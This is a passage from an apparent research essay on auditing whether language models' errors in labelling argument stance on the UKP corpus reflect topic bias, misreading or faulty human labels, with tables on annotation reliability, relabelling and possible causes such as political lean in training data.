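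The evidence only partly fits this prediction. NA or NF is the most common error on every UKP topic, but more than half of the sentences have no argument, so these errors would be common anyway. Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 confused "for" and "against" far less often than Jev, a specialised decision model, but were much closer to it in errors involving "neutral". This also fits the prediction, but errors involving "neutral" include missed arguments, which a prior towards one side does not explain.

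Pietroń and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b did make FA errors, reading some arguments for the death penalty as arguments against it, and that these errors were notably frequent on gun control. Some may be misreadings. The side a subtle argument takes is also much easier to mistake than a plain fact such as a person's occupation, so a prior can influence stance labels more, even when the text contradicts it.

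Debates also differ from names because they have no correct side for a model to remember, as it might remember a famous person's occupation. A topic prior is a generalisation about what people usually write. The gender results are a closer parallel because a first name makes one gender likely but not certain. When the text did not state the person's gender, all three models sometimes gave one against their instructions, for both famous and unfamiliar names. GPT-5.6 Luna did so about 32% of the time, Claude about 14% and Gemini about 7%. Claude and Gemini therefore acted on a generalisation even though they never filled in a remembered occupation, so their good results on occupations do not rule out a topic prior.

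Matched controls are harder to find for topics than for names. An experiment can swap a famous name for an unfamiliar one, but any real policy swapped in for the death penalty has its own debate. The nearest equivalent would be an invented policy with a neutral name.

The safeguards may not transfer well to topics either. In 2024, Li and colleagues tried an instruction similar to the reminder, which told models to judge the text and set aside any attitude towards the target. GPT-3.5 Turbo's target preference bias fell only from 28.4 to 26.8 on VAST and rose slightly on P-Stance. Llama 2 70B's fell from 7.8 to 4.9 on VAST. Newer models might follow such an instruction better. Names are easy to mask because the rest of the text usually makes sense without them, but topic words are harder to mask because they are often part of the argument.

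### The guided-discretion sentence in all six tests

Models labelled the guided-discretion sentence "against", either because of a topic prior or because they detected real criticism in it. The table shows how an auditor could use the six tests to compare these explanations. The last two columns list predicted results.

| Test | What the model would receive | Prediction for a topic prior | Prediction for detected criticism |
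|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 20 sets of 28 random words from texts on the death penalty, with a forced choice of side | mostly "against" | no steady preference |
| Reversed thesis | The original sentence, with the thesis "The death penalty should be abolished" | "for" | "for" |
| Replaced topic | The same criticism of minimum-wage laws, with the thesis "minimum wage" | "for" or "no argument" | "against" |
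| Rewritten text | A version in which guided discretion has cured the defects | "against" | "for" |
| Masked topic | The original sentence, with a placeholder for the death penalty in both sentence and thesis | "no argument" | "against" |
| No reason given | "After the rulings of the 1970s, states adopted guided discretion in death-penalty cases." | "against" | "no argument" |

The predictions differ on every test except the reversed thesis. A model might also react to the word "defects" without understanding the rest of the sentence. It would answer "against" for the minimum wage, like a model that detected real criticism, but it would also answer "against" to the rewritten text. The auditor should check for this by adding a rewrite without that word, such as "Guided discretion has made death sentences fair and consistent".

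Several of these versions need adjusting. The Supreme Court never conceded such defects in minimum-wage laws, so the minimum-wage version should leave the court out, and so should the original, to keep the comparison fair. "Guided discretion" is a term from death-penalty law and could reveal the masked topic, so a second run should mask it as well. The ACLU's text may have been in a model's training data, so the auditor should also repeat the tests with a paraphrase to check whether the exact wording affects the results.

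## Telling biased labels from misread sentences and wrong annotations

Running all six tests on every wrong label would take too long, so an auditor can sort most errors by reading them and asking four questions in order, stopping at the first answer that could explain the error.

1. **Is the gold label right?** Someone who cannot see the model's answer should label the sentence again, using the corpus definition of an argument.
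2. **Does the text settle the matter?** If careful readers could defend more than one label, the error is weak evidence about the model.
3. **Did the model misread the sentence?** A double negative or a rhetorical question, for example, could have misled it.
4. **Does the error follow the topic?** The model should make the same kind of error on similar sentences about this topic, and not on other topics.

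The question about topic comes last because bias is the easiest explanation to accept. Any wrong "against" label on the death penalty fits a prior against the death penalty, whatever caused it. However, a prior has the most influence on unclear sentences, and the earlier questions remove many of those. Counting only the errors that reach the fourth question therefore gives a low estimate of the bias, while counting all the errors gives a high one, and an auditor should report both.

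### How reliable the human labels are

Before labelling the whole corpus, Stab and colleagues tested their crowd workers on 200 random sentences per topic. Two language-technology researchers labelled the same sentences, then resolved their differences to produce a set of expert labels. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Fleiss' kappa but compares two sets of labels:

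κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The table gives the results, with GPT-5.2's accuracy under P1 for comparison.

| Topic | Expert and expert (κ) | Crowd and experts (κ) | Crowd and experts (% same label) | Crowd and GPT-5.2 (% same label) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death penalty | 0.657 | 0.576 | 77.0 | 78.6 |
| Gun control | 0.783 | 0.638 | 79.6 | 75.9 |
| Abortion | 0.651 | 0.660 | 83.4 | 79.0 |
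| Cloning | 0.712 | 0.704 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Minimum wage | 0.779 | 0.745 | 85.8 | 82.8 |
| Marijuana legalisation | 0.729 | 0.749 | 85.4 | 79.7 |
| Nuclear energy | 0.686 | 0.825 | 88.9 | 79.5 |
| School uniforms | 0.767 | 0.889 | 93.1 | 86.3 |

The crowd's average kappa of 0.723 is just above 0.7, the usual threshold for reliable labels. Pietroń and colleagues mistakenly describe this average as a level of agreement required for each label. Three topics fall below the threshold, and the lowest is the death penalty, which also has the strongest reported lean. With 200 sentences, each kappa has a margin of error of about 0.1, so the death penalty's labels may be no worse than those on gun control or abortion, but they are probably worse than those on the minimum wage.

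If the experts were scored against the crowd labels, as a model is, they would get 77.0% on the death penalty, compared with 78.6% for GPT-5.2. This is the only topic on which the model matches the crowd at least as often as the experts do, so its errors there are weak evidence of a fault in the model.

Unreliable labels could also account for some of the differences between topics. The three models in the error analysis labelled about 17% of the no-argument sentences on the death penalty "against", compared with 13% on abortion. That gap amounts to about 46 death-penalty sentences in the 2,000-sentence sample, and it would disappear if the crowd workers had overlooked 46 more criticisms of the death penalty than their record on abortion would suggest. This is possible, since they disagreed with the experts on 23% of the test sentences. But kappa measures only how much they agreed, and the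 corpus paper does not report which labels they confused, so finding out whether the crowd mostly missed criticism would require new labels.

### The recheck of 442 abortion labels

Pietroń and colleagues started to make these distinctions for abortion. They had one annotator relabel all 442 sentences on which GPT-5.2, using P3, disagreed with the gold label. The annotator also marked the borderline cases, where another label was plausible.

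| | Borderline | Clear | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements rechecked | 205 | 237 | 442 |
| Original label kept | 115 | 231 | 346 |
| Changed to the model's label | 83 | 4 | 87 |
| Changed to the remaining label | 7 | 2 | 9 |

The model was still wrong in 355 cases. In 346 of them the annotator kept the original label, and in the other 9 neither the original label nor the model was right. About a fifth of the model's apparent errors were therefore errors in the original labels, nearly all of them in borderline sentences.

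The effect on accuracy depends on three quantities:

corrected accuracy = a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × m

Here a is the original accuracy, m is the share of disagreements changed to the model's label, and r is the share of agreements whose label would change on rechecking. In a sample of 2,000 with 442 disagreements and 1,558 agreements, a is 77.9%. Of the 442 disagreements, 87 were changed to the model's label, so m is 19.7%. If every agreement was correct, r is 0 and the corrected accuracy is 82.3%, a gain of about 4.4 points.

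Nobody rechecked the labels that the model agreed with, and correcting any of them would lower its accuracy. The annotator changed 2.5% of the labels in the clear disagreements. If the same share of the agreements were wrong, the corrected accuracy would be 80.3%. If 5.6% were wrong, the whole gain from the corrections would disappear. Pietroń and colleagues acknowledge that the agreements were not rechecked and suspect that they contain fewer errors, but have little evidence for this.

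The same problem arises in medical laboratories with discrepant testing, where staff retest only the samples on which a new test and an old one disagree. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC*, a review of laboratory methods, discourages the practice because it favours the new test. In the AI study *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026), a classifier's precision, the share of its positive labels that were right, was 0.950 when an adjudicator reviewed only disagreements with the classifier. It fell to 0.900 when the review also covered disagreements between the annotators, but the researchers had also started showing annotators the full outputs, which may explain some of the drop.

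The recheck was also limited to one annotator and one topic. The study does not report whether the annotator knew that every sentence was in dispute, or could see GPT-5.2's answers. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) used a stronger procedure on four collections that test whether one text is factually consistent with another. Two experts labelled shuffled examples separately, without seeing the original or model labels, then discussed their differences. Between 28% and 62% of the disagreements between the original and model labels were errors in the original labels, a higher share than on abortion. But Nahum and colleagues also rechecked only disagreements, so their finding that models score up to 15% better on corrected labels is probably too favourable.

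The most serious omission for the question of bias is the direction of the changes. GPT-5.2's accuracy and average recall imply that about 330 of its 442 errors were sentences without an argument that it labelled as arguments. If 200 of these were NA errors and 130 were NF errors, the asymmetry index would be 0.21. The index would then fall to −0.07, removing the lean, if all 87 changes removed NA errors, but rise to 0.65 if they all removed NF errors. The published totals are compatible with either outcome.

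An auditor who repeats the exercise should include the death penalty, where the labels are least reliable, and a random sample of agreements on each topic. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes two precedents involving TACRED, a collection for identifying relations between people and organisations. Researchers who rechecked TACRED included a control sample, and a later team relabelled the whole collection. The sample of agreements has to be fairly large, because if 5 of 200 sampled agreements turned out to be wrong, the corrected accuracy on abortion could still be anywhere from about 78% to 82%.

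How texts are chosen for relabelling also matters. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet's disagreements with the original labels to choose which texts people relabelled, then tested Claude on the resulting dataset. The researchers warn that this is circular. To reduce the problem, they hid the model's output from the main annotators and also tested several other models.

### Texts that leave the stance open

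A disputed label is not always wrong. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes annotation errors, where someone chose a label for an invalid reason, from legitimate differences between readers. It cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences between AI answers. Annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure errors.

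In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested whether models and people struggle with the same texts. They took 14 classification tasks from political science, with 100 texts each, and labelled every text themselves without discussing it. Thirteen models followed the same instructions. On the seven tasks where the human labels were more reliable, the models agreed with one coder about 89% of the time when the other two coders agreed with each other, but 66% when they did not. The models also disagreed with each other far more on the texts that divided the coders.

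Much of the ambiguity came from the instructions. On one task, clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases raised the coders' agreement from about 0.27 to 0.64 on a kappa-like scale. An auditor should check the instructions before concluding that a sentence is undecidable, especially since none of the four UKP prompts explains that an argument needs a reason.

Nakamura and colleagues recommend using disagreement between models to find ambiguous texts for human review. That would save an auditor time, but it could miss a topic prior. If ten models share a prior against the death penalty, they may all label the same neutral sentence "against", and the sentence will look unambiguous. For the same reason, a gold label is not necessarily wrong when every model disagrees with it, so people should also review a sample of those sentences.

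When a text's correct label remains unclear, Nakamura and colleagues suggest calculating the result both ways. For the abortion recheck, this means counting all 205 borderline cases first as errors and then as correct answers. GPT-5.2's accuracy would be about 78% and 88%, respectively, before any correction to the agreements.

The UKP definition is stricter because it requires an argument to clearly take one side, so a sentence that could support either should be labeled "no argument". A model that picks a side is wrong under this rule, even if a reasonable reader might do the same. The model's prior about the topic could easily determine which side it picks for these sentences, so an auditor should group them separately and check the model's choices on each topic.

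### A score for how much the reader must infer

Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, offer a way to form such groups. Their Stance Inference Complexity Index rates a text and its target from 0 to 4 on seven questions:

- Is the target missing from the text?
- Is the text mainly about something else?
- Is the stance indirect?
- Does the reader need background knowledge?
- Does the reader need the surrounding conversation?
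- Could people defend different labels?
- Does the tone differ from the stance?

The index combines the average rating with the highest one, because a single severe difficulty can make the stance impossible to determine:

SICI = 0.65 × (average / 4) + 0.35 × (highest / 4)

For example, a reader might rate the guided-discretion sentence 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 0. The average is 1.71 and the highest rating is 3, so the index is 0.54, in the middle band (0.45 to 0.70).

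The table shows how GPT-4o-mini labelled tweets from SemEval-2016 at different levels of the index.

| SICI | Labelled "against" (%) | Labelled "none" (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.2 | 61.1 | 1.2 | 85.8 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 61.4 | 1.9 | 71.5 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 70.0 | 16.8 | 57.2 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 43.4 | 54.5 | 38.3 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 23.4 | 75.0 | 37.5 |

Niu and Zhang conclude that the model chooses "against" too often on easier texts and switches to "none" on the hardest. Most of the "against" labels in the easiest groups must be correct, since the model got nearly 86% of the 0.1–0.2 group right. The switch to "none" is clearer, since the model gave that label to 68 of the 87 opposing tweets among the hardest.

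In VAST, by contrast, 250 of the 288 hardest texts have a neutral gold label, so "none" is usually the correct answer for them. A high index alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether a model missed an implied stance or rightly declined to guess. Telling the two apart requires the gold label, which is another reason to check it first.

These results also suggest how a model's lean could differ between topics even if the model has no prior about any topic. If a model tends towards "against" on easy sentences and "none" on hard ones, a topic with more easy sentences will get more "against" labels. An auditor can rule this out by comparing topics only within the same band of the index. This explanation works less well for marijuana and the minimum wage, where the most common error is towards "for".

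The index needs testing on web sentences before anyone relies on it. GPT-4o-mini produced the main ratings, and although two other models gave similar ones, no people checked them. The texts were English social-media posts, and the models tested are old. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of hardest SemEval tweets. Its results table contains 299, but its experiment with different prompts covers 187, and the model did much better on those. In that experiment, the plain prompt did at least as well as every alternative, including worked examples, retrieved background and debates between models.

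### Constructions that models misread

Pietroń and colleagues also grouped the errors of GPT-5.2, gpt-oss-120b and DS70B by the sentence feature that seemed to cause them. The main linguistic types are below, with some examples paraphrased.

| Feature | Errors (approx.) | Example | Suspected failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast ("but", "although", "yet") | 6,876 | We support the Second Amendment, but must keep guns from the wrong hands. | The model follows the point that the writer concedes. |
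| Facts and statistics | 2,030 | Students without uniforms reported higher self-perception scores. | The model treats evidence as neutral information. |
| Counterfactuals and irony | 1,392 | no separate example | The model takes the words literally. |
| Inference markers ("because", "since") | 1,291 | Should we ban birth control too, since we'd be killing a "human"? | The model mistakes a premise for the writer's own view. |
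| Implicit criticism, including rhetorical questions | 813 | If students dislike uniforms, why force them to wear them? | The model misses the implied answer. |
| Pronouns without context ("it", "that") | 433 | "That's because" shooting back in a mass shooting makes things worse. | The model cannot tell what "that" refers to. |
| Multiple negation | 154 | Lower murder rates elsewhere are "not evidence of the failure of deterrence". | The model loses track of a "not". |

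The counts show where errors occurred but not what caused them, because the study does not report how many correctly labelled sentences had the same features. If a quarter of the errors and a quarter of the correct answers contain a contrast word, contrast words have not made the task harder.

When gpt-oss-120b labeled the Second Amendment sentence "no argument", it more likely treated the two halves as canceling out than gave too much weight to the opening clause, as the study claims. The opening clause supports gun rights, so giving it too much weight would have led the model to answer "against", which is the gold label.

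Contrast is also a doubtful explanation for most of the errors attributed to it. The 6,876 errors include 2,310 NA errors and 2,032 NF errors, so 63% occurred in sentences that the annotators judged to have no argument. A model that confuses a concession with a conclusion can easily reverse an argument, but it is less obvious why this would make it find an argument where there is none, unless the sentence mentions someone's objection in passing and the model takes it for the main point.

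The same errors can also appear in the evidence for topic bias. An NA error in a death-penalty sentence containing "but" counts both as a failure to understand contrast and towards the 43.2% that suggests a lean. The study does not separate misreading from bias. Its example of the lean on marijuana has the same problem, because the sentence about cocaine's medical purpose and the cartels contains "yet", one of the listed contrast words.

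Two other groups of errors look more like the effect of a topic prior. In about 1,146 cases, models added context that is common in public debate but absent from the sentence, and in about 685 they inferred an intention that the text did not support. These errors would be better evidence of bias than the overall error shares if they leaned towards "against" on the death penalty and "for" on the minimum wage, but Pietroń and colleagues do not break them down by topic.

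### The same construction on different topics

An auditor can separate misreading from topic bias by comparing how the model handles one construction across several topics. To test contrast, for example, the auditor can take no-argument sentences with and without words such as "but" on each topic, and record how often the model finds an argument and which side it chooses.

| Cause | How often the model finds an argument | Which side it chooses |
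|---|---|---|
| Contrast only | More often with contrast words | About the same mix on every topic |
| Topic prior only | About equally often with and without them | Differs between topics |
| Both | More often with contrast words | Differs between topics |

The last row could realistically occur, since a model can rely more on its prior when a sentence is confusing. If contrast words doubled the error rate on both the death penalty and the minimum wage, but the extra errors were mostly "against" on one and "for" on the other, both misreading and bias would be contributing to the errors. This comparison would need no new model runs, because the corpus already contains the sentences and the researchers have the labels.

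Rhetorical questions need more care because taking one literally produces an error in a particular direction. "Should we abolish prison too, since juries make mistakes?" mocks an argument against the death penalty, so its writer supports the death penalty. "Should we execute shoplifters too, since executions deter crime?" mocks an argument in favour. A model that takes such questions literally would get both wrong, in opposite directions, while a model with a prior against the death penalty would get only the first wrong. An auditor therefore needs equal numbers of questions mocking each side on every topic, and the same balance for double negatives.

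### Five errors sorted

The table applies the four questions to errors from the two versions of the study.

| Sentence and model's label | First question that could explain the error | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Guided discretion: against the death penalty | Gold label | The original page uses the sentence as a criticism, which the crowd workers may have missed. |
| "Some abortions happen because of societal pressures": for abortion | Open text | The sentence contains no judgement, so the reader has to supply one. |
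| Murder rates and deterrence: against the death penalty (GPT-4, in the 2025 version) | Misreading | Missing one "not" reverses the argument. |
| Cocaine and the cartels: for marijuana legalisation | Misreading | "Yet" joins two facts that could suggest different conclusions. |
| "Every parent wants the best for their child": against abortion | Topic | The sentence is plain and takes no side. |

Only the sentence about parents reaches the fourth question, and it comes from the 2025 version, where Llama mislabelled it. None of the example sentences in the 2026 version is a clear case of a model choosing a side because of the topic. A prior against the death penalty could also have made GPT-4 more likely to label the deterrence sentence "against", and a prior for legalisation could have made gpt-oss-120b more likely to label the cocaine sentence "for". Llama's error on the parents sentence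 is a possible case of topic bias. It would count as one only if Llama made similar errors on other neutral sentences about abortion, mostly towards "against", and did not do the same on other topics.

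## Possible causes of a topic lean

Pietroń and colleagues suggest that language models learn the dominant frames of each debate from their training data and then assign stances that match them. A frame is the aspect of an issue that a text emphasises, such as wrongful convictions in writing about the death penalty. The researchers did not test this, and outsiders would struggle to, because the makers of the three models in the error analysis have not published the training data.

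Other causes could produce a topic lean. The table compares the direction of the lean expected from each cause with the direction of the models' most common error. For gun control, "for" means supporting stricter gun laws.

| | Death penalty | Abortion | Minimum wage | Marijuana | Gun control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Observed direction** | against | against | for | for | against |
| Left-leaning training data | against | for | for | for | for |
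| The model's own stance | against | no lean | no data | for | for |
| Negative wording read as opposition | against | against | against | against | against |
| Dominant frames | against | slightly against | no lean | no lean | for |
| Slant of the source pages | against | slightly against | no lean | no lean | for |
| Left-leaning post-training | against | for | for | for | for |

The predictions for frames and source pages are the least certain. They use the balance of arguments in the UKP corpus as a stand-in for both, so the two predictions are identical, and the direction of the errors cannot distinguish between these possible causes.

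No explanation matches all five topics. Left-leaning data and negative wording each predict the observed direction on three, but this is weak support because random guessing would match at least three half the time. All the explanations predict "against" on the death penalty, so the clearest lean in the study doesn't help distinguish them. Gun control is the most useful topic for distinguishing them because only negative wording predicts the observed direction.

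A general tilt towards "against" could explain the results on abortion and gun control without any topic-specific cause. If the models also had a left lean, "against" errors should be rarer on those two topics than on less partisan ones. But the estimated error rates are about as high on gun control and abortion as on cloning and school uniforms.

### Political lean in the training data

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about training data. It examines three models with public and largely separate training data: OLMo 3 7B, Falcon2 11B and Pythia 12B. Two other language models classified samples of 145,000 to 474,000 documents from each collection as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

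In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Post-training then teaches it to answer requests. Post-training usually includes supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, and preference training, where it learns which of two answers people or other models prefer.

| Collection | Used for | Left-leaning (%) | Right-leaning (%) | Left per right |
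|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma3 | OLMo 3 pre-training | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino3 | OLMo 3 late pre-training | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2 pre-training | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pre-training | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | OLMo 3 supervised fine-tuning | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.28 |
| DPO mix | OLMo 3 preference training | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.46 |

The true imbalance may be larger, because the classifier found only 59% of the left-leaning articles in a set of news articles labelled by people, compared with 75% of the right-leaning ones. Ceron and colleagues also checked the result without a classifier, by counting documents from known news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of the matched documents, but 74 of the 94 outlets they looked for were left-leaning, so a high share was likely anyway.

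The researchers then compared the stances in the data with those the models expressed across eight policy areas, including migration, social welfare, and law and order. They scored the data by subtracting the number of documents opposing a policy from the number supporting it, then dividing by the sum of the two. To measure the models' stances, they used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites and collected 2,160 answers to each, varying the wording and the instructions.

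The average correlation between data and models was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. Each correlation was calculated from only eight policy areas, so the individual figures are imprecise. Falcon2's was also 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98, and Pythia's was 0.66, which was not statistically significant. Ceron and colleagues stress that the association does not show that changing the data would change the model.

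The estimate of what the data contain may also be circular, because a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, labelled the stances of the documents. If it has topic leans, they would distort the estimate, and if other models share those leans, the data and the models would seem more alike than they are. The classifier was least precise on law and order, where 69% of the stances it reported were correct.

Law and order is the policy area closest to the death penalty, and Ceron and colleagues describe its signal as the weakest in both the data and the models. In their published counts for RefinedWeb, 43% of the documents that took a side on law and order supported it. For "liberal society", the area closest to abortion, which covers civil rights and gender equality, the figure was 76%. If these broad areas determined the labels, models would lean strongly towards "for" on abortion and only slightly towards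 "against" on the death penalty. In the error analysis, the models leaned against the death penalty more strongly than they leaned on any other topic, and their most common error on abortion was in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

The policy areas may be too broad. Texts about policing could be evenly divided while texts about executions are mostly critical. Training data could therefore still explain a model's lean on a topic if that lean depends on the documents about that specific topic.

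Ceron and colleagues found a hint of this. They grouped the politically engaged documents by subject and listed the 20 most frequent subjects among left-leaning and right-leaning documents. In three of the six collections, guns and policing, and crime, punishment and abortion law, appeared only on the right-leaning list. If most of a model's training text about guns and abortion leans right, the model might tend to label arguments as opposing both gun control and abortion, as the errors suggest.

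But a subject can be more prominent on the right and still have more left-leaning documents. The Pile has 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, so right-leaning documents on a subject outnumber left-leaning ones only if the subject's share of right-leaning documents is more than 2.55 times its share of left-leaning documents. The paper does not report these shares. The abortion group also includes texts on crime and punishment. If some of them defend the death penalty, the same reasoning would predict the wrong direction for the death penalty.

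### The model's own stance

A model that tends to write against the death penalty might also classify neutral sentences as opposing it. *IssueBench* measured such leanings in writing by asking models from 2024 for essays, stories and other texts on neutrally worded issues. On a scale from −1 (every text opposes the issue) to +1 (every text supports it), the models scored between −0.51 and −0.47 on the ethics of the death penalty. American Democratic voters were almost evenly divided, at −0.04. On the ethics of abortion, GPT-4o-mini nearly always wrote neutral texts.

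*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) tested models by having them choose between two positions on 107 American debates from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. With no arguments in the prompt, the models supported the death penalty in 17.3% of answers and medical marijuana in 83.3%.

Both figures probably understate how one-sided the models were. The benchmark asked each question in six wordings, and 83.3% is five sixths, while 17.3% is close to one sixth. The simplest explanation is that the models answered consistently on five wordings and gave the opposite answers on the other, perhaps because its two options were confusing.

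Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Opus 4 mostly agreed on gun control when they chose a side, although the benchmark lists it among the issues that most divided the models. Haiku favoured gun control in 98.9% of answers. Opus 4 favoured it in only 14.4%, but it refused to answer 83.3% of the time and favoured gun control in about 86% of the remaining cases. If these stances carried over to labelling, neutral sentences about guns should be mislabelled "for", which is the opposite of the observed lean.

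The error analysis did not include any of the models from these two studies, but those models' opinions may still be relevant to it. *IssueBench* found very similar stances in models from different companies, and it included Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of the Llama models that Pietroń and colleagues tested on the death penalty.

Arguments in the prompt can easily override a model's default stance. When Triedman and Shmatikov gave Llama 3.1 405B only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, it opposed the law every time. Adding one argument in favour reduced opposition to 6.7%. A neutral sentence contains no argument to override the stance, so the stance could affect how the model classifies neutral sentences more than how it classifies arguments, as could any other topic prior.

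### Whether political leaning affects labels

Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2024), in *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*, tested more directly whether political leaning affects stance classification. They sorted the gold labels from three datasets by political side, counting support for Hillary Clinton, for example, as left-leaning and opposition to her as right-leaning. They compared how well eight models classified the two groups under four prompts.

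Performance differed significantly between left-leaning and right-leaning stances in every collection, but the models did not differ significantly from one another. Which side had the better performance depended on the collection, whereas a fixed political preference in the models should have helped the same side each time.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the models did better with left-leaning or right-leaning stances. Its text reports better results for right-leaning stances on the SemEval-2016 tweets and for left-leaning stances on tweets about the 2016 election, but its table of scores mostly shows the reverse for both. Either way, the side with better results differs between the two sets of tweets. The text and table match only for news articles, where the models did better with left-leaning stances.

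The SemEval result could also arise if a model simply used one label too often. Ng and colleagues counted "against" as the right-leaning stance on all five SemEval targets, which include legal abortion and the feminist movement, so such a model would seem politically biased. The election tweets avoid this problem because supporting Donald Trump and opposing Clinton both count as right-leaning.

The models were also old, with GPT-3.5 among the best known. For those models, the study gives little reason to think that political preference was the main cause of labelling errors, but it suggests that the texts and their annotations matter a lot. Asking the models to consider a text's political bias before labelling it did not remove the differences.

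### Negative wording taken for opposition

Texts about executions, abortion and shootings contain many negative words whatever their stance. In a 2024 study of stance bias, Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B tended to label negative texts "against" and positive texts "support", even when those labels were wrong.

RStd, the spread of a model's recalls, measured the problem as it did target preference bias, but with the texts grouped by tone instead of target. The spread was larger for tone in all six combinations of model and collection. The gap was widest for GPT-3.5 Turbo on tweets about US politicians, where the spread was 23.7 points for tone and 5.4 for target. For these two models, tone was at least as serious a source of imbalance as the topic.

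Warning the models in the prompt that tone was a misleading cue did little to help. Llama 2's spread rose on all three collections. GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 27.1 to 23.8 on the SemEval tweets, barely changed on the politicians collection and rose on VAST. Newer models may handle tone better.

If newer models still make this mistake, it could explain the result on gun control. "The gunman killed twelve people" is a negative sentence that takes no position on gun laws. A model that treats negative tone as opposition would label it as opposing stricter gun laws, although people more often cite shootings as an argument for them.

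The same mistake would also lead a model to label sentences about low pay or drug cartels "against", but the most common error on the minimum wage and marijuana was "for". A modified explanation fits those topics better. The model might take criticism of a practice as opposition to it, but take a description of a problem as support for the proposed remedy. It would then label negative sentences about executions and abortions "against", and negative sentences about poverty wages and the illegal drug trade "for".

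This version matches four of the five topics and fits the sentence about cocaine and the cartels. It fails on gun control, because shootings are a problem that gun laws are meant to solve. It is also based on the observed errors, so they cannot be used to test it.

An auditor could test the role of tone without new model runs. People who haven't seen the models' labels could rate the tone of the no-argument sentences, and the auditor could then compare the labels across topics for sentences with the same tone. If the gap between the death penalty and the minimum wage disappeared, tone would be enough to explain it. Otherwise, something else about the topic would have to be involved.

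### Dominant frames and loaded words

The frame explanation is hard to test because almost any result can be made to fit it. Someone who finds a lean against the death penalty can attribute it to coverage of wrongful convictions, but could just as easily have attributed a lean in favour to coverage of murder victims. A fair test has to measure how common each frame is before looking at the model's classification errors.

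Every topic in the table has competing frames. Writers discuss the minimum wage in terms of poverty or job losses, marijuana as medicine or a health risk, abortion as a woman's choice or the ending of a life, and guns as a danger or a right. A lean depends on which frame dominates and how strongly a model associates it with a side, so knowing that these frames exist is not enough to predict one.

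GPT-4 classified the "innocent man" sentence that Pietroń and colleagues reported in 2025 as containing no argument. This counts against a simple version of the explanation, in which any hint of a wrongful conviction triggers the label "against".

Frames could also cause a lean through particular words. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". All ten shifted towards the side that usually uses the term, in both multiple-choice and free-text answers.

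The difference between the two wordings averaged 0.88 points on a five-point scale for the seven models with downloadable weights. Across all ten models, it was 1.01 points on gun control but only 0.28 on immigration. Changing the wording reversed the side a model's answers supported in 16.9% of pairs for the downloadable models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. In the closed models' multiple-choice answers, the side reversed in 20.9% of pairs for GPT-6 Luna, but in no more than 0.9% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

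Adding a politically charged assumption to the question had a larger effect, averaging 1.22 points for the downloadable models. For example, a question about immigration might begin with its pressure on public services or its contribution to economic growth. These questions differed in more than a few words, so some of the effect may have come from models agreeing with the assumption.

The experiment measured the models' own answers rather than their labels for other people's texts, but it suggests how wording could affect classification. A model might label a neutral sentence "against" only because it mentions "the unborn child", a phrase associated with abortion opponents. If such sentences are common among the UKP errors, the wording of the texts may explain the lean without a topic prior.

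An auditor can test whether loaded words cause the lean by replacing "unborn child" with "fetus", or "gun safety laws" with "gun control", and classifying the sentence again. A changed label suggests that the loaded words are the cause, while a label that stays on the same side under every wording suggests that the cause is the topic or the rest of the sentence.

### The pages behind the sentences

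The lean could also come from the web pages that supplied the corpus. A sentence from a campaign page can make no clear argument on its own but still contain traces of the page's position, such as a critical verb or a selective fact. The guided-discretion sentence from the ACLU is the best example.

If the top search results for the death penalty were mostly critical, many of the topic's no-argument sentences would contain faint criticism. A model that detected this criticism would make NA errors even without any prior expectation about the topic.

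The balance of arguments in the corpus supports this explanation on the death penalty but not on gun control. On marijuana and the minimum wage, the arguments are too evenly balanced to account for a lean towards "for".

That balance estimates the pages' slant only indirectly, because one long advocacy page can supply more arguments than several short ones. Since the original pages are archived, an auditor can sort them by type and position. The table shows what to expect for no-argument sentences about the death penalty.

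| Source of the sentence | If the page's slant causes the lean | If a topic prior causes the lean |
|---|---|---|
| Page opposing the death penalty | mostly labelled "against" when wrong | mostly "against" |
| Page supporting the death penalty | mostly labelled "for" when wrong | mostly "against" |
| Encyclopedia or court document | no clear direction | mostly "against" |

The comparison should count pages as well as sentences, because sentences from the same page are likely to share its tone and vocabulary. The comparison would also show whether the lean is likely to reappear elsewhere. If the lean comes from the pages, a collection of neutral documents should produce much less of it.

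### Post-training

Post-training could strengthen a lean from pre-training or create a new one. In the data Ceron and colleagues examined, OLMo 3's post-training datasets were less political than its pre-training data but much more one-sided. Supervised fine-tuning data took significantly stronger stances than the combined pre-training data in five of the eight policy areas, and preference data did so in three.

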